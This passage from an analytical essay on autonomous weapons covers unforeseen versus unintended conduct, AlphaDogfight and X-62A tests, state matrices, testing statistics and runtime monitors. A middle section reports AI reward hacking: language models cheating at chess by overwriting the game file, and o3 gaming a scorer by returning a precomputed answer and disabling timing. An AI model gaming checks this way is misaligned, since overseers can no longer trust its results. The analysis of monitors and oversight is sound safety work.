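Treating everything unforeseen as unintended gives the right answer for the ambulance and the quiet radios but the wrong one for the route through the ravine. Under that rule, the munition's success in case A would be a reason to deactivate it. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can deal with situations that nobody could plan for. If a weapon took only routes its operators had foreseen, a missile on a preset course could replace it, and an enemy could learn the course.

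*AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) describes a move that the program AlphaGo made in its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The program had calculated the odds of a human making that move as 1 in 10,000, and Lee was so stunned that he left the room. Hardly anyone expected the move, but it would be odd to call it unintended, since AlphaGo's makers had built it to win.

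The argument wrongly assumes that people intend only what they can picture in advance. A passenger who asks a taxi driver for the fastest way to the airport intends the driver to take whichever route is fastest, even if it is an alley the passenger has never heard of. In Bratman's terms, the passenger has an incomplete plan and leaves the driver to fill it in. People can even intend what they expect not to happen. A basketball player who shoots from the halfway line intends to score, though she knows she will probably miss.

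The word "unintended" also changes meaning between the last premise and the conclusion. It can mean that nobody intended something, or that it went against what somebody intended. In Bratman's example, a marathon runner knows the race will wear down his shoes. He doesn't intend the wear, but it doesn't conflict with anything he intends, and nobody would stop him over it. If "unintended behavior" is to be a reason for switching off a weapon, it should have the second, stronger meaning, because every flight includes thousands of small movements that nobody specifically intended.

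The directive calls for tests to show that weapons "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. A defender of the argument could quote this phrase, but nobody can predict each move of a weapon that is responding to an enemy who keeps changing tactics. The anticipation must therefore concern something more general, such as whether the munition finds command vehicles and leaves other vehicles alone. The directive also lists unanticipated battlefield situations only as a possible *cause* of failure, so a weapon that copes well with one has not failed.

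A more modest version of the argument is correct. Unforeseen conduct is a good reason to investigate, even if it isn't enough to show that anything went wrong. If nobody foresaw the conduct, then probably nobody checked whether it was safe. In case A, the power line may supply a hospital, and the next munition to fly under the line may hit it.

### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

Learning systems produce surprises of this kind quite regularly. The best-known military example comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. In its AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams had less than a year to train software agents to fly simulated F-16 fighters in close combat. A small Maryland company, Heron Systems, won the final in August 2020. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organizers' own account, report that its agent beat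 Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five of its fights against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. (Scharre gives the score as 15–0, but DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) also has 5–0.)

Heron's agent won largely through head-on gun attacks. It turned toward its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Human pilots in training normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not attack each other head-on. Scharre reports that the agent learned the tactic by itself.

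DeMay and colleagues explain how such learning works, using the practice opponents that their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built for the contest. An agent tries actions in the simulator, receives a reward or a penalty, and gradually adopts whatever earns the highest total. It trains against frozen copies of its own earlier versions. Once it wins often enough, the trainers add a copy of it to the pool of opponents, and the next version has to beat that one too. Nobody writes down a maneuver at any stage. A convention such as the 500-foot rule affects the agent only if someone builds it into the simulator or the rewards.

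Trainers can speed up training by giving agents extra rewards for conduct that experts consider good, such as getting behind the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that this tends to encourage behaviors that are "often unintended or not in the spirit of the game". An agent that earns points for being behind its opponent may learn to stay there and never fire. The laboratory mostly preferred to give its agents gradually harder tasks.

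The head-on attacks show that both officers' arguments work badly. The rules of the contest allowed these attacks, so by the first argument they were intended from the start, regardless of what anyone thought of them. By the second argument, the answer depends on who is watching and what they have already seen. The attacks were unintended when they first surprised people, but by the last day Banger had watched the earlier rounds and was trying to evade the attacks, so everyone foresaw them. The same maneuver would have stopped being unintended within three days, although neither the agent's tactics nor anybody's goals had changed.

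DARPA's program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the goal was to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could learn basic maneuvers and use them successfully. For that purpose, the head-on attack resembles case A, an unexpected way of getting what people wanted. As a tactic for real combat, it may be closer to case E. The 500-foot rule helps prevent training accidents, but it also matters in combat, where a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose his own aircraft. If a simulator gives full credit for the kill and leaves out the debris, nothing in training teaches an agent to avoid it. The agents also had perfect information about their opponents' position and movement, which real pilots never have.

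Even in real combat, a maneuver that would be a defect in a crewed jet could be an advantage in a drone, because an air force might gladly trade a cheap drone for an enemy fighter. Scharre also expects militaries to welcome superhuman speed and precision that would look unfair in a game.

### What changed on the X-62A

DARPA and the Air Force then moved from simulators to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI agents can fly with safety pilots aboard. In September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. By then the team had added many of the limits that a human pilot takes for granted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the earlier simulations had no rule against overstressing the airframe, so the team added one before the live dogfights. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one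 of the companies involved, lists criteria for breaking off a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum distance between aircraft of 1,000 feet, twice what human pilots normally keep in training.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft fought head-on, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video described in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

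During early test flights, pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, though Shield AI does not mention that it broke any limit. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. Apparently the pilots had wanted something the existing limits did not cover, and they could describe it only after watching the aircraft do something else.

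Later work on the X-62A made the limits themselves harder to break. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that keeps the aircraft within set limits whatever its pilot does. The method, called a control barrier function, is easiest to see with a minimum altitude. If *h* is the aircraft's height above that minimum, the software permits any command that keeps

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. The closer the aircraft is to the minimum, the more slowly it may descend. With *α* at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 5,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 500 feet per second. At 100 feet above, it may descend at only 10 feet per second, and at the minimum it can't descend at all. In flights in September 2024 the system passed all 14 of its test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A person was flying, so these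 flights did not test the guardrails against the inventiveness of an AI pilot.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the regular fleet, with a human supervising. In August, Bennet (2026) reported in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* on two more X-62A programs, in which the aircraft followed AI commands within limits its users had set. A similar barrier around the commander's square would prevent case C, but not the cases of the ambulance or the quiet radios, because both happen inside the limits.

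### Foreseeing a kind of event

In case D the commander knew that some munitions would hit farm equipment but did not know that one would hit this particular pump, and both facts matter. If she launches 200 munitions over a campaign, and each attack has an independent 2 percent chance of this error, she should expect about four errors. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. Yet before each attack, she would be right to think that an error was very unlikely.

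The first officer could also argue from the 98 percent figure that the commander may have intended a few errors. Since the House of Lords decided *Woollin* (1998), English criminal law has allowed a jury to find that a defendant intended a death if his actions were virtually certain to cause it and he knew this. But the rule helps courts decide who is guilty of murder, and it deliberately treats some people who did not aim at a death like those who did. The commander did not need any of the errors, and nobody on her staff would have tried again if a munition had missed the pump.

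The directive's goal of "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements also implies that an engagement can be unintended even if its risk was accepted. If accepting the risk made an engagement intended, there could be no acceptable level of unintended ones. The engagement of the pump is therefore unintended, though the commander learns little new about her munitions from it.

That changes if the errors come too often. If the true rate is 2 percent, the chance of five or more such errors in the first 50 attacks is about 3 in 1,000. Each error would be of a familiar kind, but that many would suggest that the weapon's error rate was underestimated in the trials or that the countryside here differs from where they were held. Someone who checked each strike separately and marked it as a known error would miss this.

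*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), draws a similar distinction for AI in general. It separates technical predictability, whether a system performs as consistently as its past performance suggests, from operational predictability, whether people can anticipate its individual actions. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may hardly ever fail, but the people who send it in can't know what it will do at each turn because they don't know what is down there. In his view, all autonomous systems are operationally unpredictable to some degree. The munition in case A can likewise be highly reliable and still take a route that the staff did not expect.

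Earlier work focused more on accidents. Scharre's report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly connected parts, because the parts interact in ways nobody anticipated. Scharre argued that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends heavily on how much damage it could do before a person regained control. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) applied the same theory and raised similar concerns.

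A common reply is that soldiers are unpredictable too. They panic, misread maps and take revenge, so a weapon should be judged against them. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, opposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, partly because such weapons might one day cause less harm than human fighters. The comparison is fair, but an average may not show how the mistakes are distributed. Scharre's 2016 report pointed out that people tend to make different mistakes, while copies of the same software may all make the same one. A tired gunner might mistake one ambulance for a command vehicle, but in case B every munition would attack every ambulance that carried that radio.

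Scharre's later enthusiasm for inhuman tactics is consistent with his earlier warning, because he recommends experiments and wargames so that militaries learn the strengths and weaknesses of such systems before they rely on them. He also notes that AI players often cope badly with small changes in the rules of a game. OpenAI's agents for the computer game Dota 2 won more than 99 percent of over 7,000 games online, but their engineers had to alter the model each time the developer updated the game. A weapon system with an excellent record can likewise be unprepared for unfamiliar circumstances, such as an ambulance with an unusual radio.

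### Following instructions against their purpose

Researchers have recorded conduct similar to Case E in many AI systems. They call it specification gaming or reward hacking. A system meets the literal terms of a task, or scores well on the measure of success, in a way that defeats the point of the task.

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than they are. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 percent. One method was to overwrite the file that stored the positions of the pieces. o1-preview wrote in its reasoning that the task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

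Battlefields, like the experiment, have openings that nobody thought to close. The munitions in case E exploited the enemy crews' habit of switching off their radios, much as the cheating in the experiment exploited an unprotected file. The comparison holds even if the experiment invited cheating by leaving the file unprotected and making honest play almost hopeless.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found the same problem in more ordinary work. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) covers programming and research tasks that software scored automatically. On one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program run faster. Instead, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and disabled a step needed to measure the time. On one set of tasks, o3 gamed the scoring in about 30 percent of 128 runs, compared with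 fewer than 1 percent of more than 1,000 runs on a larger and more varied set. METR thought this was probably because the model could see exactly how the software calculated its score in the first set.

For weapons testing, the gap between those two rates matters more than either rate alone. A munition could do well in a long and varied series of trials because, in nearly all of them, the only way to score well was to do what the commander wanted. Testers would then learn little about how it would behave on the one mission that offered an easier way to score.

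Misunderstanding may explain some of this conduct. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, argue that AI systems cannot yet accurately interpret intent, and that people must therefore be able to intervene, redirect or end what a system is doing. METR's results suggest that a system may also describe correctly what people want and still do something else, because its training rewarded a high score. When METR's researchers asked o3 ten times whether its cheating was in line with the user's intentions, it answered no every time. Better understanding of orders would not prevent such behavior, which strengthens the case for letting people intervene.

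These were language models working on computers, and newer models have since replaced them, so the percentages can't be applied to any particular weapon. But the cause carries over to the munitions. Their designers measured success by whether radios went quiet, and a radio can go quiet for reasons that don't help the crossing.

The argument from authorization is surely wrong about case E. It implies that the munitions' conduct was intended because they did what their instructions required, but those instructions existed for the sake of the crossing. Nobody used force, so case E can only be unintended *behavior*, and it clearly is if a specification's purpose counts as well as its wording.

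### What the commander would have said

The third column of the table, which records what the commander wanted, matters most. For mistaken identity, the useful test was whether the people in charge would still have fired if they had known what they were firing at. A slightly wider test works here, which is whether the commander would have approved the conduct as a way of carrying out her order if someone had described it to her before launch, with all the relevant facts. She would have approved the route in case A. She would have refused the ambulance, the pump and the circling over quiet radios. She might have accepted the loss of a certain number of pumps during the mission, but that isn't the same as approving an attack on one.

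In case C, her answer depends on the reason for the boundary. She would gladly have allowed another 200 meters if she chose ten kilometers because it was a round number, but not if she chose it because a friendly patrol was just beyond the line. Even if she was pleased with the result, the munition broke its limits, so the directive's terminate-or-ask rule applied. A munition that crosses a boundary to hit a good target will probably also do so to hit a bad one. An investigator should therefore record the breach whether or not the strike counts as unintended.

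Hindsight can distort this test. After a disaster, a commander can sincerely believe that she would never have approved what the weapon did, and after a success she may remember having hoped for something like it. What she wrote and said before launch is better evidence, especially the stated purpose of the operation. For example, the order "silence the command vehicles so that the brigade can cross safely" is enough to establish that case E went wrong, but it would not be enough without the clause about the brigade.

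Sometimes there is no answer to whether the commander intended the conduct. For example, a munition might go some time without attacking the command vehicles, then attack a truck that is relaying their messages with the same type of radio. The commander never thought about relay trucks, and her staff disagree about what she would have said. If plans are incomplete, as Bratman thinks, some will neither include such conduct nor rule it out.

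Such gaps need different treatment under the two official phrases. If nobody intended to attack relay trucks under any suitable description, the attack on the truck was an unintended engagement. This default is sensible because the use of force ought to need a positive reason. Applying the same default to "unintended behavior", down to every turn and change of altitude, would bring back the objection that a weapon could never adapt. If the munition had only flown a strange circuit around the truck and moved on, the gap in the plan would be a reason to ask the commander what she wanted and write her answer into the next order.

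## Turning intent into limits that can be checked

A staff officer who is told why an operation matters can usually work out what to do. A munition can't, because no sensor measures whether an attack serves the purpose of an operation such as a river crossing. Engineers therefore substitute things that sensors can measure, such as radio frequency, position and time of day.

First, people rewrite the weapon's purpose as limits on targets, area, time and conditions. Engineers then list the states the weapon can be in and the allowed transitions between them, and testers describe its behavior in each state. During use, a monitor compares the weapon's behavior with the limits. Behavior that defeats the purpose can still go undetected at every step.

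### From purpose to limits

The commander at the river turned her wish for a safe crossing into three limits: a radio signature, a ten-kilometer square and a deadline of six o'clock. She could also have set a maximum wind speed, since trials had shown that her munitions were inaccurate in stronger winds.

Each limit stands for part of what she wanted, but can be met without achieving it. The signature stood for "vehicles that direct the artillery", so an ambulance with the same radio became a target, and switched-off radios counted as success. The deadline stood for "before the brigade is exposed", but if the brigade starts 40 minutes late, the munitions still stop at six and leave it unprotected. The wind limit stood for "when the munitions are accurate", but heavy rain might spoil their aim on a still day.

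The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behavior are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. Its example is a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. The requirements "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool" contradict each other, because the tool is an object. If engineers instead list the objects the arm must not touch, it may knock over anything they leave off the list. If they state only the general goal, the designer doesn't know what to build.

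People who set limits for weapons face the same choice between a limit that states the purpose and one that a machine can check. "Attack no medical vehicles" states the purpose, but the munition needs some way to recognize a medical vehicle. "Attack no vehicle with a red cross on its roof" is easy to test, but it doesn't protect an ambulance whose cross is covered in mud.

According to the guidebook, people overlook such gaps because plans for using a system traditionally leave many assumptions for human readers to infer. For example, a gunner doesn't need to be told that an ambulance with an army radio is still an ambulance.

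### Operating states and permitted moves

The Department of Defense directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which means one value or a list of values. Its "state transition matrix" characterizes the system's ability to move from one state to another. The directive gives no example, but an invented matrix for the river munitions might look like this:

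| From | To search | To track | To attack | To safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | On entering the square | Never | Never | Always |
| Search | – | When a signature matches | Never | Always |
| Track | When the signal disappears | – | When a second check matches, inside the time and area limits | Always |
| Attack | When the target is lost | Never | – | Until two seconds before impact |
| Safe | Never | Never | Never | – |

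In the safe state, the munition disarms its warhead and flies to empty ground.

A table like this makes some faults easy to catch. For example, a munition is forbidden to go straight from transit to attack, whatever its target, so software can detect that move immediately without assessing the target.

The directive's word "ability" suggests a record of what the system can do, but a monitor needs a record of what the system is permitted to do. Both are useful, because comparing them shows where engineers need to add a lock, for example when a munition is able to go from transit to attack but isn't permitted to.

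Real matrices also grow quickly. If ten yes-or-no facts describe the munition's status, such as whether its data link works and whether its satellite navigation agrees with its compass, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states and more than a million possible moves between them. That is too many to examine one by one, so engineers group similar states. The grouping can hide important differences, for instance if the munition behaves well in "track" when navigation is good but badly when navigation is jammed.

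Even a perfect matrix would have allowed the attack on the ambulance, because the munition went from transit to search to track to attack, and every move was permitted. The munitions that circled over the silent radios stayed in the search state, so they made no forbidden move either. The matrix controls the order of events, but trained software inside one of its cells determines whether a signature "matches". If engineers retrain that software, the munition may attack different vehicles while its matrix stays the same.

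### Testing each state

Testers next put the weapon into each state and record what it does. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions. Testers must measure, among other things, how often a system performs its tasks correctly and how often it performs "unintended tasks". The manual does not define "unintended" either, so someone has to decide which results count as unintended tasks.

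One of its rules requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, so that developers can't tune a system to pass a known test. The set must include out-of-distribution samples, meaning examples unlike those in the training data. This helps, but people still choose the samples. An ambulance with a command vehicle's radio will be in the test set only if someone on the test team thought of it or happened to include one.

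The manual also does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method that produced the head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight, although systems that use them are the most likely to surprise people. The department plans to add both when test procedures mature. The directive's general requirement of rigorous testing still covers weapons trained by reinforcement learning, but their testers have less detailed instructions.

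Rare errors are hard to rule out by any kind of testing. If a weapon makes unintended decisions at a rate *r*, the chance that *n* independent trials show none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *r* need this chance to be 5 percent or less, which takes about 3/*r* trials without an error. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means roughly 30,000 trials.

Flying 30,000 live munitions is impractical, so most trials have to be simulated, and their results apply only to the conditions simulated. If the simulation includes no ambulance with a radio that could trigger an attack, even a million trials without an unintended engagement can't show how the weapon would respond to one.

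### What "acceptable levels" could mean

A weapons program needs numbers to define "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements. The Department of Defense directive assigns the undersecretary for research and engineering to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. *MIL-STD-882E*, the safety standard the directive cites, provides one vocabulary for such thresholds. The standard dates from May 2012, and its current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), includes one later change.

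Engineers who follow the standard give each hazard a severity and a probability. According to AcqNotes' *Risk & Safety Management*, a reference page for acquisition staff, severity depends on the potential death or injury, environmental damage or monetary loss. A hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic, and one that could put at least three people in hospital is critical. The two lower categories are marginal and negligible. The two ratings together give a level of risk, and the higher the level, the more senior the official who must accept it.

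| Chance over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

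The numbers in the standard are examples, and programs may use verbal descriptions instead. A separate "eliminated" level covers hazards that no longer exist.

With these categories, a weapons program could require that an unintended engagement able to kill someone be "improbable" over a munition's life. The risk would still be rated medium, because no deadly hazard can be rated low unless engineers eliminate it. That is consistent with the directive, which accepts some risk. The categories also work for missed shots because they rate potential harm. The missile that narrowly missed the second Super Hornet would count as catastrophic.

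The rating depends heavily on what counts as an item. If software makes one unintended and potentially deadly decision in 10,000, a loitering munition that makes five targeting decisions on its only flight has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of such an error. That probability is rated "remote", so the risk is "serious". A ship's gun that makes 10,000 decisions over its life has a 63 percent chance of at least one error, which is rated "frequent", so the risk is "high". A fleet of 1,000 of the munitions has a 39 percent chance of at least one error. A program could make its software look safer by dividing the same decisions among more munitions, so anyone setting an "acceptable level" has to specify whether it applies to a decision, a mission, a weapon or a fleet.

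The severity scale's highest category is crude because it covers both a single death and the 290 deaths on Iran Air Flight 655. The scale also omits political damage. A patrol boat that drifts too close to a foreign frigate may cause no injuries or physical damage, and so be rated negligible, unless the engineers also count the shooting that might follow.

The standard acknowledges that risk is harder to assess for software. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the record of similar valves, but most software has no comparable record. The standard therefore also classifies software by how much control it has over dangerous functions. The more control it has, and the worse the possible accident, the more analysis and testing it needs. This classification sets the amount of work required but doesn't provide an error rate, so developers can complete all of the work and still not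 know how often their munition will pick the wrong vehicle.

### Changes after testing

Test results apply to one version of a weapon in one set of conditions, and both change. The Department of Defense directive requires the department to keep collecting data after a weapon's first operational test, in which its users try it in realistic conditions. Any later change to the system must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers have to look for new operating states and test each one. If the state transition matrix changes, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

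The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent head of testing, decides how these rules apply to a particular weapon. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that roughly halved the director's staff.

The rules suit conventional software better than trained software. If an engineer adds a new attack mode, the matrix changes and everyone can see that the weapon needs more tests. Retraining the software that recognizes targets may change the weapon's behavior far more without adding a state or a transition. The general rule on changes still applies, but people could disagree about whether the ability to recognize an ambulance is a "critical safety feature".

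Retraining is also fast. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that a company may finish the next version of a model before the government has finished testing the last one. Even small changes to the training data can shift a model's behavior in ways that are hard to interpret. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review happens during development instead of after it. This should reveal problems earlier, but a weekly update might still need 30,000 clean trials.

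A change in the environment can invalidate a weapon's test results even if its software stays the same. This would happen if the enemy started issuing its ambulances the same radio as its command vehicles. The monitoring that the directive requires is meant to catch such changes too. For weapons that need senior review, officials must also verify before fielding that a "monitoring regime" covers changes in the environment, data inputs and use.

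This kind of monitoring shows the department when to retest a weapon, which may take months. It isn't designed to stop a munition in flight. The Department of Defense manual comes closer to that by requiring test organizations to support "automated alert or disengage systems" and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. They must also make it possible to detect data drift promptly. Data drift is a growing difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. The program manager must set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding.

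The Department of Defense guidebook calls checking these limits in flight "runtime assurance". A monitor checks the system for departures from expected behavior and responds with anything from an alert to a safe shutdown. The guidebook describes finding the boundary of safe behavior as a significant challenge, because the boundary has many dimensions. For example, a munition's speed, height and fuel may each be within limits but together leave it unable to break off an attack.

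### What one alarm is worth

A monitor that only checks fixed limits, such as the edge of the square, should rarely raise a false alarm, but it will miss the ambulance. To catch unintended conduct inside the limits, a monitor has to check for signs that something is wrong, and such signs are unreliable. The following invented example shows how far an alarm from such a monitor can be trusted.

One in every 10,000 of a weapon's decisions is unintended. The monitor catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million decisions:

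- 100 are unintended, and the monitor flags 95 of them
- 999,900 are sound, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them

That makes 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 0.9 percent. There are roughly 105 false alarms for every real one, even though the monitor seems excellent. In general, if *r* is the base rate (the share of all decisions that are unintended), *s* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of sound decisions that it flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

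*p* = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *r*))

This monitor scores very differently on the manual's measures of performance. It catches 95 percent of real cases (its recall), but only 0.9 percent of its alarms are real (its precision). Its decisions are correct 99 percent of the time (its accuracy), but a broken monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct 99.99 percent of the time. A test report that gave only accuracy would therefore make the broken monitor look better.

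Whether to stop the weapon depends on *p* and on what is at stake. Let *C* be the cost of stopping a weapon that was behaving soundly, and *L* the loss avoided by stopping one that was not. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C* and an expected benefit of *pL*. The benefit is greater when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

and rearranging this gives

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If deactivating a sound weapon causes a loss of 1 unit and deactivating a faulty one avoids a loss of 50, the threshold for deactivation is a fault probability of 1/51, or about 2 percent. After one alarm the probability is 0.9 percent, which is too low to justify deactivation. If a brief pause causes a loss of 0.2 and avoids the same loss of 50, the threshold falls to 0.2/50.2, or about 0.4 percent, so one alarm is enough to justify a pause.

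Totals for the million decisions lead to the same conclusion. Either deactivating or pausing the weapon at every alarm would avoid losses of 4,750 units, but deactivating it would itself lose 9,999 units, while pausing it would lose about 2,000.

The assumption that a pause avoids the whole loss is generous. A pause helps only if someone uses it to find out what is happening, and that person will sometimes be wrong. In this example, pausing is worthwhile if it prevents at least 42 percent of the loss. If it prevented all of the loss, there would never be a reason to deactivate the weapon, because pausing gives up less. If it prevented 80 percent, deactivation would become the better choice once *p* passed about 7 percent.

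The base rate matters more than anything else in the example. With the same monitor and the same costs, the results are:

| Unintended decisions | Chance that an alarm is real | Is a pause better than carrying on? | Is deactivation better than carrying on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | No | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | Yes | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | Yes | Yes |

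An alarm makes the odds that a decision was unintended *s*/*f* times higher, which is 95 times here, whatever the odds were before. Deactivating a weapon after a single alarm becomes worthwhile when about 1 in 4,750 of its decisions is unintended, and pausing it becomes worthwhile at about 1 in 23,750. Testers would need tens of thousands of clean trials to establish whether a weapon is above or below those thresholds, so a commander may well have to choose without knowing.

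A second alarm about the same decision raises the probability from 0.9 percent to about 47 percent if it is independent of the first. But two alarms from one monitor about one vehicle are hardly independent, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time will probably cause another. A second monitor with a different type of sensor, such as a camera alongside a radio receiver, would help much more.

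### What the calculation leaves out

The model treats each decision as separate. When errors share a cause, such as a wrong target description, stopping after the first one avoids all the later losses, so *L* is much larger than the harm from a single strike. With *L* at 500 instead of 50, the threshold for deactivation drops to 0.2 percent, and one alarm is enough to justify deactivating the weapon.

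*C* varies even more. It may be the price of one drone for a munition searching empty countryside, or many lives for a ship's gun during a missile raid. When *C* equals *L*, an operator should stop the gun only if its conduct is more likely than not to be unintended. A single fixed threshold for both situations will be wrong in at least one of them.

An enemy who learns what sets off the monitor can also trigger false alarms. Even without enemy interference, an operator who has dismissed many false alarms in a row is likely to dismiss a real one.

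Weighing *C* against *L* requires measuring dead civilians, lost drones and a failed crossing in the same unit, which many people would refuse to do. The law also forbids this weighing once it is apparent that a target is civilian, so the stopping rule is most useful while people are still unsure what the weapon is doing.

The calculation's most basic omission is the judgment about intent on which its 95 percent figure depends. To measure how many unintended decisions a monitor catches, testers need a set of decisions already labeled as unintended, and they can label only the kinds of mistake they recognize. The monitor may catch 95 percent of those mistakes and none of the kinds that nobody has thought of.

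### Unfamiliar conditions

Engineers try to deal with this by building monitors that learn what normal data look like and raise an alarm when new data look different. These monitors don't need examples of each mistake. Public figures on how well this works in weapons are hard to find, and the best evidence comes from research on image recognition.

Early results were discouraging. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles could rate pictures of house numbers as *more* typical than the training photographs. A 2023 benchmark called OpenOOD v1.5 compared dozens of newer detectors. One of its measures is how often a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, where guessing would score 50 percent. On a large set of everyday photographs, the better detectors scored about 95 percent when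 the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, but only around 80 percent when they were similar.

The detectors did considerably worse when they also had to accept familiar objects in altered conditions, such as in blurred pictures. A munition needs both abilities. It should continue if it encounters a command vehicle in the snow and pause if it encounters an ambulance with a command vehicle's radio, even though the snow may change the data more than the ambulance does.

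Detecting unfamiliar data also has theoretical limits. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that in some general settings no algorithm can learn to do it reliably, though it becomes possible under narrower assumptions. A weapon with a small set of known surroundings, such as a gun on a fixed base, is closer to those assumptions than a munition that roams over a city. All of this work predates today's models, and detectors have probably improved, but better detectors would not remove these limits.

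Unfamiliar conditions can also make an alarm misleading in the invented example. Suppose the weapon moves to a new region, where its rate of unintended decisions rises tenfold to 1 in 1,000, and the monitor's rate of wrongly flagging sound decisions also rises tenfold, to 10 percent. The chance that an alarm is real is still 0.9 percent. An operator who judges each alarm separately therefore has no more reason to deactivate the weapon than before, even though it now errs ten times as often.

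The change does show up in the number of alarms, which rises from about 10 per 1,000 decisions in the old region to about 100 in the new one, far more than chance could explain. A commander could therefore set a limit on the rate of alarms, in addition to the rule for single ones. If the rate exceeded that limit, the tested figures would no longer apply, and neither would any calculation based on them that had justified leaving the weapon on. The weapon might still be behaving as intended, because the fault could be in the monitor alone.

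## Who decides that a weapon's conduct was unintended

Directive 3000.09 names the officials who approve autonomous weapons, the offices that test them and the commanders who use them, but it does not assign anyone to decide whether an engagement was unintended. In practice, several people make that judgment at different times, each with different information.

| When | Who judges | Information available | Power to act |
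|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Senior officials | Design, test results, planned use | Approve or refuse the weapon |
| Before use | Testers | Behavior in trials | Report whether it meets the standard |
| Before use | Lawyers | Design, planned use, the law | Advise that it would be unlawful |
| During use | Operator | Whatever the screen shows | Stop an engagement, if the weapon allows it |
| During use | Commander | Purpose of the operation, reports from others | Give, change or cancel orders |
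| During use | Automatic monitor | Sensor readings and fixed limits | Raise an alarm or shut functions down |
| Afterward | Military investigators | Logs, recordings, testimony | Make findings, recommend discipline |
| Afterward | Congress | Pentagon reports, hearings | Change laws and budgets |
| Afterward | Courts | Evidence from the parties | Punish or award damages, if they can hear the case |
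| Afterward | Other states | Their own radar data, wreckage, witnesses | Protest, refuse bases or overflight |

### Officials, testers and lawyers

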